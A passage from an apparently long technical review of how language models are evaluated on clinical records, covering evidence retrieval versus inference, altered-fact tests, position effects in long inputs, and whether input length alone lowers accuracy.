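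There are good reasons to expect g to be above chance. On EHRNoteQA's multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-32B did far better than chance with no record at all. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical agent scored 75.1% with the evidence it had retrieved, 58.5% when the researchers replaced that evidence with irrelevant text, and 54.6% when they removed it. Another version, trained only to reach correct answers, lost just 5.2 points when they replaced its evidence.

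But g can also be below chance. A model that finds the invented patient's creatinine value from 2023 but misses the latest one will approve the wrong dose every time. If every question were like this, g would be close to zero, and f for Gemini-3-Flash would be about 0.87.

A no-record baseline can't detect this, because a model that misses the evidence still reads the rest of the record, including any outdated values. A better way to measure g is to delete the evidence from the record and ask the question again. The record must not mention the deletion, because the mention alone can stop a model from answering. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, Andrew (2026) gave models synthetic clinical notes and asked whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as the start of treatment, allowing them to decline. When Andrew added a sentence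 saying that the timing information had been omitted, but left the evidence and the rest of the note unchanged, the share of notes for which Mistral Small 3.2 gave an answer fell from 58.9% to zero.

Andrew then had a language model delete the timing from the notes without mentioning the deletion. As a control, the model also reworded the notes lightly while keeping the timing. A small BERT model answered all 81 of the test notes without explicit timing and got 59.3% right, compared with 93.8% for the originals. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored about 35%. However, the remaining wording implied the order of events in 44 of the 81 notes, so the 59.3% isn't a clean measure of g. Removing every trace would be even harder in a real record, where clinicians have pasted the same facts into many notes.

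Even with a good estimate of g, the formula treats finding the evidence as all or nothing, although a model may find two of the three facts it needs. It also assumes that the questions for which a model finds the evidence are typical. If they are easier than average, the true a for them is higher than the evidence-only score, and f is lower than the formula gives.

### What else changes when the evidence is supplied

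Selecting the evidence for a model also tells it which facts matter. In the evidence-only setting of *ObGynLongBench*, the instructions even state that another physician selected the items and that they cover the information relevant to the decision. For a question about the invented patient's bleeding risk, the evidence list would include the naproxen from the orthopaedic note. A model that would never have connected a knee painkiller with bleeding might do so once the painkiller is one of four items listed.

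The evidence-only score can therefore be too high as a measure of inference, because choosing the relevant facts is part of the reasoning. The drop in score with the full record then includes errors where the model read a fact but didn't recognise its importance, and the formula counts these as failures to find the fact. Questions that depend on something being absent have a similar problem. A model given only the two dates that bound the invented patient's gap in treatment can subtract them without checking the rest of the record for other anticoagulants.

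An experiment could locate a model's difficulty more precisely by supplying the evidence in stages. *DocScope* (2026) does this for long documents outside medicine. Models first get only the pages that contain the evidence, then also the location of the relevant regions on those pages, and finally the facts. The main bottleneck was extracting the facts. A single comparison between giving models the full document and giving them the facts could not have shown this. For a patient record, the stages could be whole notes, then passages, then single facts.

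Even if a model finds every relevant fact in a long record, it may reason less well than it would with a short list, which would lower a. Accuracy in *ObGynLongBench* declined as records got longer, but that alone doesn't show why. Suppose Gemini-3-Flash answered 74% of questions correctly, rather than 79.1%, once it had found the evidence in the full record. With g at 25%, f would then be 0.89 instead of 0.81. If a were 68.7%, f would be 1, meaning the model had found everything.

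An experimenter could give the model the full record and repeat the evidence just before the question. The input would still be long, but the model would no longer have to find the evidence. If it still scored lower than when given the evidence alone, the surrounding text must be interfering with its reasoning.

### Checking the source as well as the answer

Researchers can try to observe f instead of calculating it. This is easiest with a search agent, because its queries leave a log. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) measures the share of the required record sources that an agent queried for the correct patient and period. It separately checks whether the evidence the agent cites supports each claim in its report. The share of sources queried is an upper limit on how often the agent found the evidence, because an agent can't find the latest creatinine in laboratory results it never opened, and may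 read the wrong line in results it did open.

A model that reads the whole record in one pass leaves no such log. *ObGynLongBench* uses a model judge to rate, from 0 to 5, how much of the supporting evidence each model draws on when it explains its answer. Four judges agreed fairly well on a sample of 100 explanations. But when an explanation omits a fact, the ratings can't distinguish a model that used the fact without mentioning it from one that found the fact but didn't realise it mattered.

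Kim and colleagues ask the model directly, by following each question in EHRNote-ChatQA, their benchmark of June 2026, with one about the source. Their scores for answers, sources and both together make it possible to calculate how accurate the models were when they named the right source and when they didn't:

| Model | Source correct | Answer correct when source correct | Answer correct when source wrong |
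|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4% | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.2% | 98.4% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 44.8% | 83.8% | 82.4% |

The source question is probably difficult for reasons of its own, so a model may find the evidence and still name the wrong source. For example, some of the wrong options name sections whose headings sound right but whose text doesn't support the answer. If naming the right source meant that the model had found the evidence, the three columns would be f, a and g, and Ministral-3-3B would be almost as accurate without the evidence as with it. That would require nearly all the questions to be answerable without the right passage, which seems less likely.

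The source score helps a clinician who wants to verify an answer, but it is a poor estimate of f. The correct sources were hard to establish, and the medical experts who reviewed the benchmark changed 5.3% of the reference sources but only 1.3% of the reference answers. A model also names its source after it has answered, so it can choose a plausible section that it never used.

The results for whole conversations may matter more to that clinician. Each conversation has about eight questions with their sources, and later questions often build on earlier ones. Gemini 3 Flash got every answer and source right in 52% of conversations, and GPT-5.4 did so in 38%.

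A model can also reach the right answer from the wrong records. In *Testimony from Timelines*, He, Subbalakshmi and colleagues (2026) had models test claims about reports of side effects after vaccination. One claim was that pain typically comes before weakness. Of the 22 reports that gave an order for the two, 18 supported the claim and four contradicted it. One system counted only the 18 supporting reports. It still reached the right verdict, because 18 out of 22 is enough to support the claim, but it would have made the same mistake if most of the reports had contradicted the claim.

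### Changing one fact

An experimenter can also test whether an answer depends on the evidence by changing the evidence. If the invented patient's latest creatinine is 1.3 mg/dL instead of 1.6, the patient meets only one of the three criteria for a reduced dose. The recommended dose is then 5 mg again, so the right answer to the dose question changes from no to yes. A model that simply associates old age and weak kidneys with smaller doses will answer no both times.

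Such tests are most informative when a model gets credit only for answering both versions correctly. A model that never changes its answer then scores zero, and one that guesses at random among four options gets credit one time in 16 on average. The experimenter should also change an irrelevant detail, such as which knee hurts, to check that the answer stays the same.

Changing one fact in a long record can take many edits. A creatinine value, for example, may recur in later notes, and a doctor may have written that kidney function is getting worse. If these statements stay the same, the record contradicts itself and may still support the model's old answer. The editing rules in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026), which apply to diagnostic cases, therefore allow several edits when a fact is repeated or another statement directly conflicts with the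 change.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used short synthetic case descriptions, in which finding the facts should be easy. It included 5,383 pairs of cases, each with an original and an altered version. The altered version replaced the findings that distinguish one disease from a similar one, so the correct diagnosis changed but most of the description stayed the same. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. In the altered versions of those cases, it kept the old diagnosis 52% of the time, switched to the correct new one only 29% of the time, and otherwise chose a third disease.

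Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96%, so faulty pairs can't explain many of the errors. Because there was so little text to read, the errors are more likely failures to weigh the evidence than failures to find it. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models may do better.

An experiment could combine the altered-fact test with the evidence-only comparison by making the same change in a short and a long text. If the answer changes only in the short text, the model can use the fact but has overlooked or discounted it among the others in the long one. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this design. The study took admission notes for 1,001 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV and changed one vital sign at a time, for example raising the heart rate from 89 to 120 beats per minute. Eight models then predicted whether the patient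 would die in hospital.

An average of 4.4% of the changes reversed the prediction when the models read the whole note, compared with 21.9% when they read a short template containing only vital signs and demographic details. The models may have overlooked the altered number in the longer text, but a whole note also contains the patient's symptoms and medical history, which can rightly outweigh a single heart rate. Because the altered heart rates are invented, there is also no known correct prediction for these patients.

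More frequent changes in predictions aren't necessarily better. The same models also predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, choosing from four about equally common ranges. Using templates instead of whole notes raised the share of changed predictions from 3.4% to 29.0%, but accuracy on the unaltered cases was hardly better than chance, at 29% with whole notes and 26% with templates.

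Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, altered complete records of hospital stays by having a language model reword a passage in one note and then add a diagnosis, phrased as a possibility, that the record didn't support. The control record had the same rewording without the diagnosis, so the rewording could not explain any difference between the summaries. Another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, summarised both versions of each record. The added diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in that of the control in 24.6% of cases when it was related to the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it wasn't.

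Standard quality scores for the summaries did not reflect the difference. A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be truly unsupported. Seven of the 14 appeared in the summary, and five of those would probably have led to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. When an added diagnosis did not appear in the summary, the model may have missed it or sensibly left it out. Asking directly about the diagnosis would be a better test of whether the model had found it.

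An answer that follows the altered text shows that the model used the text, but not that the model exercised good judgment. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models clinical trial reports in which the treatment's name was replaced throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. The models mostly drew the same conclusions about the replacement that the trials supported for the original treatment. Even when the models were instructed to be sceptical, each model's share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average.

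If someone changed the invented patient's creatinine from 1.6 to 16 mg/dL, an altered-fact test would count a model as correct if it applied the dosing rule and recommended the lower dose. But a doctor who saw a tenfold rise would first ask the laboratory whether the decimal point was missing.

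## Does it matter where in the record the evidence lies?

Moving a fact within a record, without changing it, tests whether a model uses the fact equally well wherever it appears. For the invented patient, an experimenter could put the August 2021 discharge summary at the start, middle or end of the input and ask each time why the doctors stopped warfarin. The question, the evidence, the other notes and the total length stay the same, so if accuracy over many such questions changes, position must be the cause.

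The inference also stays the same wherever the summary appears. A model that explains the bleed correctly when the summary comes last has the knowledge it needs. If it fails when the summary is in the middle, it has missed the passage or given it too little weight. A position effect is therefore one of the clearer signs of a retrieval failure.

To isolate the effect of position, each question has to appear with its evidence in every position. Sorting a benchmark's questions by where their evidence already lies doesn't do this, because questions about a patient's first years in the record differ from questions about last week in many ways besides position.

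### The original experiment

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph answers. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 passages of at most 100 tokens each. One passage contained the answer. The rest were distractors, the passages that a search program ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. For the question of who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, for example, one distractor was about Maria Goeppert Mayer, a much later winner. The researchers reordered the passages to change the position of the one with the answer.

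Models were usually most accurate when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and least accurate when it was in the middle. Moving the passage could lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by more than 20%. The model scored 88.3% with only that passage and 56.1% with no passages. When the passage was in the worst positions among 20 or 30, the model scored lower than it did with no passages.

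The distractors may have supplied plausible wrong answers. The instructions also told the model to use only the search results, so when it missed the right passage it may have set aside an answer it remembered. In either case, a model that misses the evidence in a long text can do worse than one with no text. The formula for estimating how often a model finds the evidence would give a negative share here with the 56.1% as the accuracy without evidence.

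Liu and colleagues also ran a test with almost no natural language in it. Each model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and, given one identifier, had to return the other in its pair. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but the accuracy of a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window fell to 45.6% when the pair was at the worst position in a list of 300. When the question came before the list as well as after it, the same model got every item right. These models process text from left to right, so when the question comes only at the end, they process the whole list before they reach the identifier they have to look up.

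Repeating the question hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages. Knowing what to look for is enough to match a string of random characters, but not to tell which of 20 relevant-looking passages holds the answer. Most questions about a patient record are more like the Wikipedia test, because many notes mention the same drugs and diagnoses.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and 30 passages total at most 3,000 tokens, about a tenth the length of the average pregnancy history in *ObGynLongBench*.

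### Newer models and longer texts

Accuracy doesn't always follow a U-shaped curve as the answer moves through the input. *HELMET* (2024) placed the answer at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the answer was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with answers in the middle than at the start. Some, such as Llama-3, still did better with answers near the start.

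The size of the effect also varies greatly between models. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a block of evidence supported or refuted a claim. They placed the block at 11 different positions in a text about llamas, at four fixed lengths from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. On one of their three datasets, where half the claims were true, Qwen2.5-7B judged 62% of the claims correctly with no evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. With the evidence halfway through the llama text, it scored between 52% and 63%, depending on the length, which is roughly the same as or worse than with no evidence. With the evidence at the very start or end, it scored between 67% and 76%.

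Qwen3-32B, which is newer than Qwen2.5-7B and more than four times as large, scored 80% to 84% with the evidence at the start and 76% to 83% with it halfway through. The llama text contained nothing that could be mistaken for the evidence, so confusion between similar passages is unlikely to explain Qwen2.5-7B's losses.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage test with much stronger models. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and put the right passage in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst position, without extended reasoning:

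| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's 2.1-point gap in English amounts to about ten questions out of 500. The five scores would probably differ a little even if position made no difference, so a gap this small may be mostly chance. But Li and colleagues report a distinct U shape for most of the models, which suggests that position has some effect.

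The newer test was also easier, because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same dataset, whereas Liu and colleagues chose passages that a search program had ranked as relevant. A question about a Nobel Prize is easier to answer when the other 19 passages are about unrelated subjects. The drop from more than 20% to about two points therefore overstates how much models have improved. Within the newer test, though, every model read the same kind of passages, and in English the smallest model's gap was about three times as large as GPT-5.2's.

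Reasoning models were even steadier across positions. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions for which DeepSeek-V3.2 gave more correct answers over all five positions with extended reasoning than without it. In 38% of these cases, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting passages, and in 28% it had not identified the most relevant passage. They found no clear reason for the remaining third. Some of the benefit of reasoning therefore came from weighing passages against each other, which a model has to do wherever they appear.

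Twenty Wikipedia passages are short compared with a patient record, so a two-point gap at that length doesn't rule out a larger one at 100,000 tokens.

### Moving a whole problem

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, used longer inputs and moved a complete reasoning problem instead of a fact. They placed a school mathematics exercise either in the middle of the input or at the very end, and filled the rest with one of three kinds of text: similar exercises with worked solutions, similar exercises without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and news articles.

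The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they moved the exercise from the end to the middle of a 64,000-token input (slightly less for DeepSeek-V3.2). They report results with unrelated prose only for the five older models, which come first:

| Model | Solved exercises | Unsolved exercises | Unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
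| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | |

Each score is based on only 50 exercises, so changes of a few points mean little, but the large changes are far beyond what chance would produce. When the filler consisted of solved exercises, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the exercises placed at the end of the input and 8% of those placed in the middle. Three of the four newer models lost almost no accuracy with that filler. When the filler consisted of unsolved exercises, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points at every length tested.

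Zhang and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a positional explanation, but they concede that unanswered questions used as filler may be causing a narrower kind of distractor interference. The second explanation has much in its favour. An input of 64,000 tokens can hold hundreds of unsolved exercises, and a person given them all would ask which one to solve. The last exercise is the natural choice, so when the target exercise is moved to the middle, the model may read it correctly but answer a different one.

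The wrong answers support the same conclusion. When the exercise was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the solution to a filler exercise, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Some matches are coincidences, since the solutions are often small whole numbers and a longer filler contains more of them, but coincidence is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

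Zhang and colleagues also tried putting two copies of the exercise in the middle of 8,000-token inputs, surrounded by unsolved exercises. Kimi k2.5's accuracy rose from 40% to 92%, and MiMo-v2-Flash's from 22% to 70%. Neither copy was near the end, so position can't explain the improvement. Repetition makes one exercise stand out, which would help if it was unclear which one to solve. It also gives the model a second chance to find the exercise, so the result doesn't settle why accuracy rose.

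With one copy in the middle and another at the end, all nine models scored within four points of their end-position scores. Both explanations predict this, because the last copy is in the favoured position and also shows which exercise to solve.

A further test used multiple-choice science questions, with other, unanswered science questions as filler. Three of the older models scored 28 to 46 points lower than they did without filler, even when the target question was at the end, which should have been the easiest position. They apparently confused the target with the filler questions.

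Solved exercises make a fairer test of position because only one exercise in the input lacks a solution, so a careful reader can tell which one to work on. Most of the newer models passed this test, but Qwen2.5-7B failed it. In a separate analysis of its errors at 8,000 tokens, every wrong answer it gave when the unsolved exercise was in the middle matched the solution to the last exercise in the input, so it seems to have repeated the last solution it had seen.

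Unrelated prose does not compete with the evidence, and in that text three of the five older models lost at most two points at 64,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B still lost about 30 points when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a different random sample. That agrees with its results in the llama text and is good evidence of a true position effect in that model.

In clinical question answering, the doctor's question is normally separate from the record, so the model doesn't have to search for it. The losses among unsolved exercises therefore probably have little bearing on this task. But a model can be similarly unsure which evidence to use, as with the invented patient's several creatinine results.

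### A 21.9-point gap in patient records

The main clinical evidence comes from Basu, who reports a difference of 21.9 points between parts of the record. The data are from the MedAlign benchmark, which also supplied the 83 instructions in Basu's test of search methods.

For *MedAlign*, Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) asked 15 clinicians in seven specialties what they would want an AI assistant to do with a patient's record. The clinicians wrote their requests without seeing any particular record, which kept the requests close to daily work and protected patients' privacy. Removing near-duplicates left 983 instructions. The researchers used keyword search to pair instructions with suitable patients, and clinicians wrote reference answers to 303 of the instructions, drawing on the whole record. Of these 303, 223 are requests to retrieve or summarise something, such as the latest annual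 check-up.

The dataset contains 276 records with 37,264 documents. More than 80% of the records exceed 32,000 tokens, which was the longest context window among the models tested. Clinicians graded the answers of six model variants:

| Model variant | Tokens it could read at once | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reading the record in stages | about 30,000 per stage | 65.0% |
| GPT-4 | 32,768 | 60.1% |
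| GPT-4, restricted | 2,048 | 51.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2,048 | 35.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2,048 | 33.3% |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 2,048 | 31.7% |

Basu located the reference answer in the record for 270 pairs of patient and question. Basu then divided the timeline into tenths, from the earliest event to the latest, and calculated these variants' accuracy for each tenth, using exact matches for values and word overlap for free text. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, for answers between 20% and 30% of the way through the timeline, and lowest, at 37.6%, for those between 70% and 80%.

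Accuracy is lowest well past the middle of the timeline and highest away from the edges, so neither point is a good fit for the U-shaped curve Basu describes. Basu defines the middle as the stretch from 30% to 70%, which excludes both the best and the worst tenth. Average accuracy was only 2.0 points lower in the middle (43.2%) than elsewhere (45.2%). Basu also places the 67.8% of answers that lie between 10% and 90% of the timeline in the trough, but that stretch covers four fifths of the timeline and includes the tenth with the highest accuracy.

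The 21.9 points could also be chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from 46.3% to 71.0% for the best tenth and from 23.2% to 52.5% for the worst, which implies standard errors of roughly 6 and 7.5 points. If all ten tenths had the same true accuracy and each measured score had a standard error of 7 points, the expected gap would be:

expected gap between best and worst of ten = 3.08 × 7 ≈ 21.6 points

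The factor 3.08 is the average range, in standard errors, of ten independent values from a normal distribution. The other eight tenths may have narrower intervals, in which case chance would produce a somewhat smaller gap. Basu reports an interval of 17.7 to 45.2 points for the gap. The fact that this interval excludes zero is not evidence of an effect, because the best of ten scores can't be lower than the worst.

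Even a gap too large for chance wouldn't establish a position effect, because nobody tested the same question with its evidence in different places. Each tenth contains different questions about different patients. If the tenth from 70% to 80% happens to contain more requests for long summaries, word overlap will be lower there even if position has no effect. An answer also has no single position if it draws on several notes or if clinicians have copied it forward.

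For most of the variants, the position of evidence in the record also didn't match its position in the input. Four of the six could read only 2,048 tokens, under 3% of the average MedAlign record, so much of the evidence never reached them. The variant that read in stages took the record in pieces of about 30,000 tokens, so a fact halfway through a 60,000-token record would have been at the end of one piece or the start of the next. Only the unrestricted GPT-4 read a long stretch of the record in one pass, and for most patients even that wasn't the whole record.

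Basu reports that all six variants nevertheless did worst in the same tenth and treats this as a sign that the effect is general. It seems more likely that the questions in that tenth were harder, since all the variants answered the same questions, even though they received different parts of the record in different ways.

Basu's later experiment with Qwen2.5-7B doesn't show a weakness in the middle either. When the model received the record directly, cut to about 16,000 tokens, it correctly answered two of the 30 questions with evidence in the middle of the timeline and one of the other 53. Three correct answers are too few to support any conclusion about position.

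### Clinical tests that place the evidence deliberately

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to the controlled design. It inserts a French sentence stating a medical fact, such as a dose of morphine, at the start, middle or end of a biomedical text of 512 to 8,192 tokens. The task is to determine whether a given fact is in the text. The false versions use the same kinds of sentence with other values, so detecting a mention of a painkiller isn't enough.

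This is a yes-or-no test of pure retrieval for encoders, models that classify text but don't write answers. The dataset has 1,500 pairs of items, of which 15% are for testing. If the test pairs are spread evenly over five lengths and three positions, each combination has about 15, enough to reveal a large drop in performance when the evidence is in the middle, but not a drop of a few points.

Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, took 500 real discharge letters of 1,000 to 3,000 words from a Swiss hospital and inserted two invented sentences into half of them. One sentence said that the dinosaur is called Jackson and the other that Jackson is purple. The model had to give the dinosaur's colour, which meant connecting sentences a quarter and three quarters of the way through the letter. Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score of 99.8% and Mistral Small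 99.7%.

The sentences were always in the same two places, so the experiment can't measure a position effect. The near-perfect scores show that neither model had much trouble with the interior of a short letter. But a purple dinosaur is easy to spot among diagnoses and drug doses, and these letters are far shorter than most patients' records. Neither test varies where the evidence for a clinical question appears in a patient's whole record.

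### Why the ends may have an advantage

Nearly all the chat models discussed here are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, a token takes in information from the tokens before it, but not from those after it. An early token can therefore reach the end of the text by many routes, through all the tokens in between, while a late token has few. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates the effect for a simplified, untrained model in which every token draws equally on itself and all earlier ones:

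influence on the last token = (ln(1/x))^(H − 1) ÷ (H − 1)!

Here x is the position as a fraction of the text and H is the number of layers. With one layer, every position has the same influence. With two, the influence is 2.3 a tenth of the way through the text, 0.7 halfway and 0.1 at nine tenths. With three, the values at those positions are 2.7, 0.2 and less than 0.01, so adding layers increases the advantage of text near the beginning.

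The last token has a separate advantage. Each layer adds to a token's existing content instead of replacing it, so some of the last token's content passes directly to the output. Chowdhury found the predicted pattern in an untrained 24-layer version of Qwen2, and a broadly similar pattern after training.

This calculation explains less about the end of a text than about the beginning. The last token usually belongs to the question or to the formatting after it, so its advantage doesn't automatically extend to the note just before the question. Chowdhury suggests that training spreads this advantage to earlier tokens. Many models also encode the distance between tokens in a way that favours nearby text, though Chowdhury found that this made no difference before training. The formula measures influence, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that influence directly measures accuracy or that training can't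 overcome the bias.

Training data can create or remove a model's preference for certain positions. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model trained on questions accompanied by search results. If the most misleading results always come first, the model learns to favour later passages. If the right passage is equally likely to be anywhere and the others are in random order, position carries no information and the model does best to ignore it. Four controlled changes to the training data shifted the models' preferences in the predicted directions.

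They then trained small add-ons for existing models on shuffled passages. The training target was the answer that the same model gave when it saw only the right passage. For Vicuna-7B, this took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one graphics card. These are its percentages of correct answers by position among 20 passages, as graded by a model judge:

| | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
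| Before | 62.8 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 63.5 |
| After | 58.4 | 61.5 | 64.6 | 68.1 | 73.9 |

The dip in the middle disappeared, but the curve now rose towards the end and the score at the first position fell by 4.4 points. Asking for short answers gave a flatter curve. If an hour of training can change the curve of an old 7B model in this way, the architecture alone doesn't determine how a model handles the middle of a text. Larger models may have small gaps partly because of what they learned in training, although Li and colleagues didn't test this.

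### Notes in date order

If a record is in chronological order and the question follows it, the newest notes come right before the question. The invented patient's creatinine value from November 2025 would therefore be well placed. The 2021 bleed would be somewhere in the middle, where an older model might miss it, although it is one of the most important facts for a doctor considering an anticoagulant.

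Date order also makes position informative in the sense Ma and colleagues describe. The last statement about a drug or a laboratory value is usually the current one, so a model that favors the end of the record will often be right. It could report the latest creatinine correctly by taking the last value it read, without comparing dates. An experimenter could detect this by reversing the order of the notes while leaving their dates unchanged. A model that relied on position would then answer 1.0, the value from 2019.

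Reversing the record leaves notes in the middle where they were. Shuffling would move them, but it would also make the sequence of events harder to follow, which alone might lower accuracy. A better method is to keep the notes in date order and change which ones surround the evidence. Suppose the input has room for 100 notes. The experimenter could include ten notes from before the August 2021 discharge summary and 89 from after it, then 50 and 49, then 89 and ten. This would move the summary from near the start to the middle, and then to near the end.

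The experimenter would have to match the notes for length and average the results over many patients, because the surrounding text changes between versions. They would also have to edit later notes that mention the bleed again, because otherwise the versions with more later notes would contain more copies of the evidence.

Developers who use a search program can choose the order of the excerpts. Liu and colleagues suggest moving the most relevant ones towards the start, which made sense for the models of 2023. However, this puts the excerpts out of chronological order, so a model has to reconstruct the sequence from the dates. For a model with a position gap as small as GPT-5.2's, date order is probably better for questions about change over time, provided the gap stays small in inputs as long as the 50,000 tokens of excerpts that Cahoon and colleagues supplied.

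## Does a longer record lower accuracy by itself?

A longer patient record has more tokens to read and tends to contain more material that could mislead a reader, such as old medication lists. The patient is also likely to have more illnesses, which makes the questions harder. If a model does worse on long records, any of these three differences could be the cause. A hospital needs to know which, because shortening the record won't fix errors caused by the complexity of the patient's illnesses.

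*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), a study of logic problems, shows how easily the effects of text length and the number of reasoning steps get confused. In its first set of problems, those that took more steps to prove also had longer texts, and a statistical analysis attributed nearly all the errors to length. A second set used the same range of text lengths for every number of steps, and there the two factors mattered to a comparable degree. Patient records resemble the first set, because questions about longer records also tend to take more reasoning steps.

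### Adding text to the same problem

To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter has to keep the evidence and the question the same and add text irrelevant to both. Levy and colleagues did this in *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024). According to Liu's *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), this work helped show that padding can worsen a model's reasoning even when the input is still short.

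Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, went further by checking whether the model could still retrieve the evidence. They split short problems into evidence and question and put filler between the two, keeping the evidence in one piece at the start so that it was easy to find. The four tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and writing short computer programs (HumanEval).

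In a separate run, the model had to copy the evidence and the question word for word, and any deviation counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, as many as with no filler. Yet its accuracy on these problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model lost nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

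Retrieval declined more in other cases. On the addition task, Llama's recitation score fell by 17 points, while its accuracy fell by 85. Mistral-7B, the other model in this test, lost 29 points on reciting MMLU problems but only 20 on solving them.

Even the 970 perfect recitations show only that Llama could copy the evidence when told to. In the scored run, it had to give the number of the right option immediately, so it could not copy the problem first. It may have failed to use text it could have recited. The layout of the MMLU problems was also unusual, because filler separated each problem from its answer options. Doctors normally ask questions about a record without such a gap.

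Essays can distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried blank space as filler, first between the evidence and the question and then before both. Finally, they masked the filler. Masking prevents the model from drawing on the filler at all, but the question keeps its position 30,000 places after the evidence. These are the changes in Llama's accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each filler:

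| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Blank space between | Blank space before | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 96–97% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| School mathematics | 86–88% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| MMLU | 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Programming | 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |

On MMLU, accuracy fell by about 20 points or more regardless of the filler's type or position, as would be expected if length alone caused the drop. On the addition task, accuracy fell by 20 to 85 points, so the filler's type and position mattered a great deal. Masked filler should have done the least harm because it can't distract the model, but in mathematics and programming it did much more harm than visible blank space in the same position.

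### Are blank space and masks neutral?

Liu's experiments suggest that masking itself lowers accuracy. A model had to give the code from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" placed within a longer text. With 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence around it, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Masking leaves a long jump in the position numbers, and models don't encounter such jumps in training.

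Blank padding can also lower accuracy for reasons other than length. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was neutral text and 36.0% when it included blank padding. Two of the three fillers that Du and colleagues used may therefore exaggerate the effect of length. The third, essays, is closer to what a model normally reads but can distract it. Liu didn't test MMLU with visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens and accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

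Liu attributes failures in long texts to competition from similar statements. When the filler consisted of other sentences about secret codes, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But some of those sentences gave a different code for the river, and nothing in the text showed which code was right, so any reader would have had to guess. Some inputs of up to 2,048 tokens had no such contradiction, and the five models still answered 97% to 100% of those correctly.

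The result is therefore better evidence about contradictions than about similar-looking text. A reader can often resolve such contradictions in a patient record. For example, the invented patient's four creatinine values are each dated.

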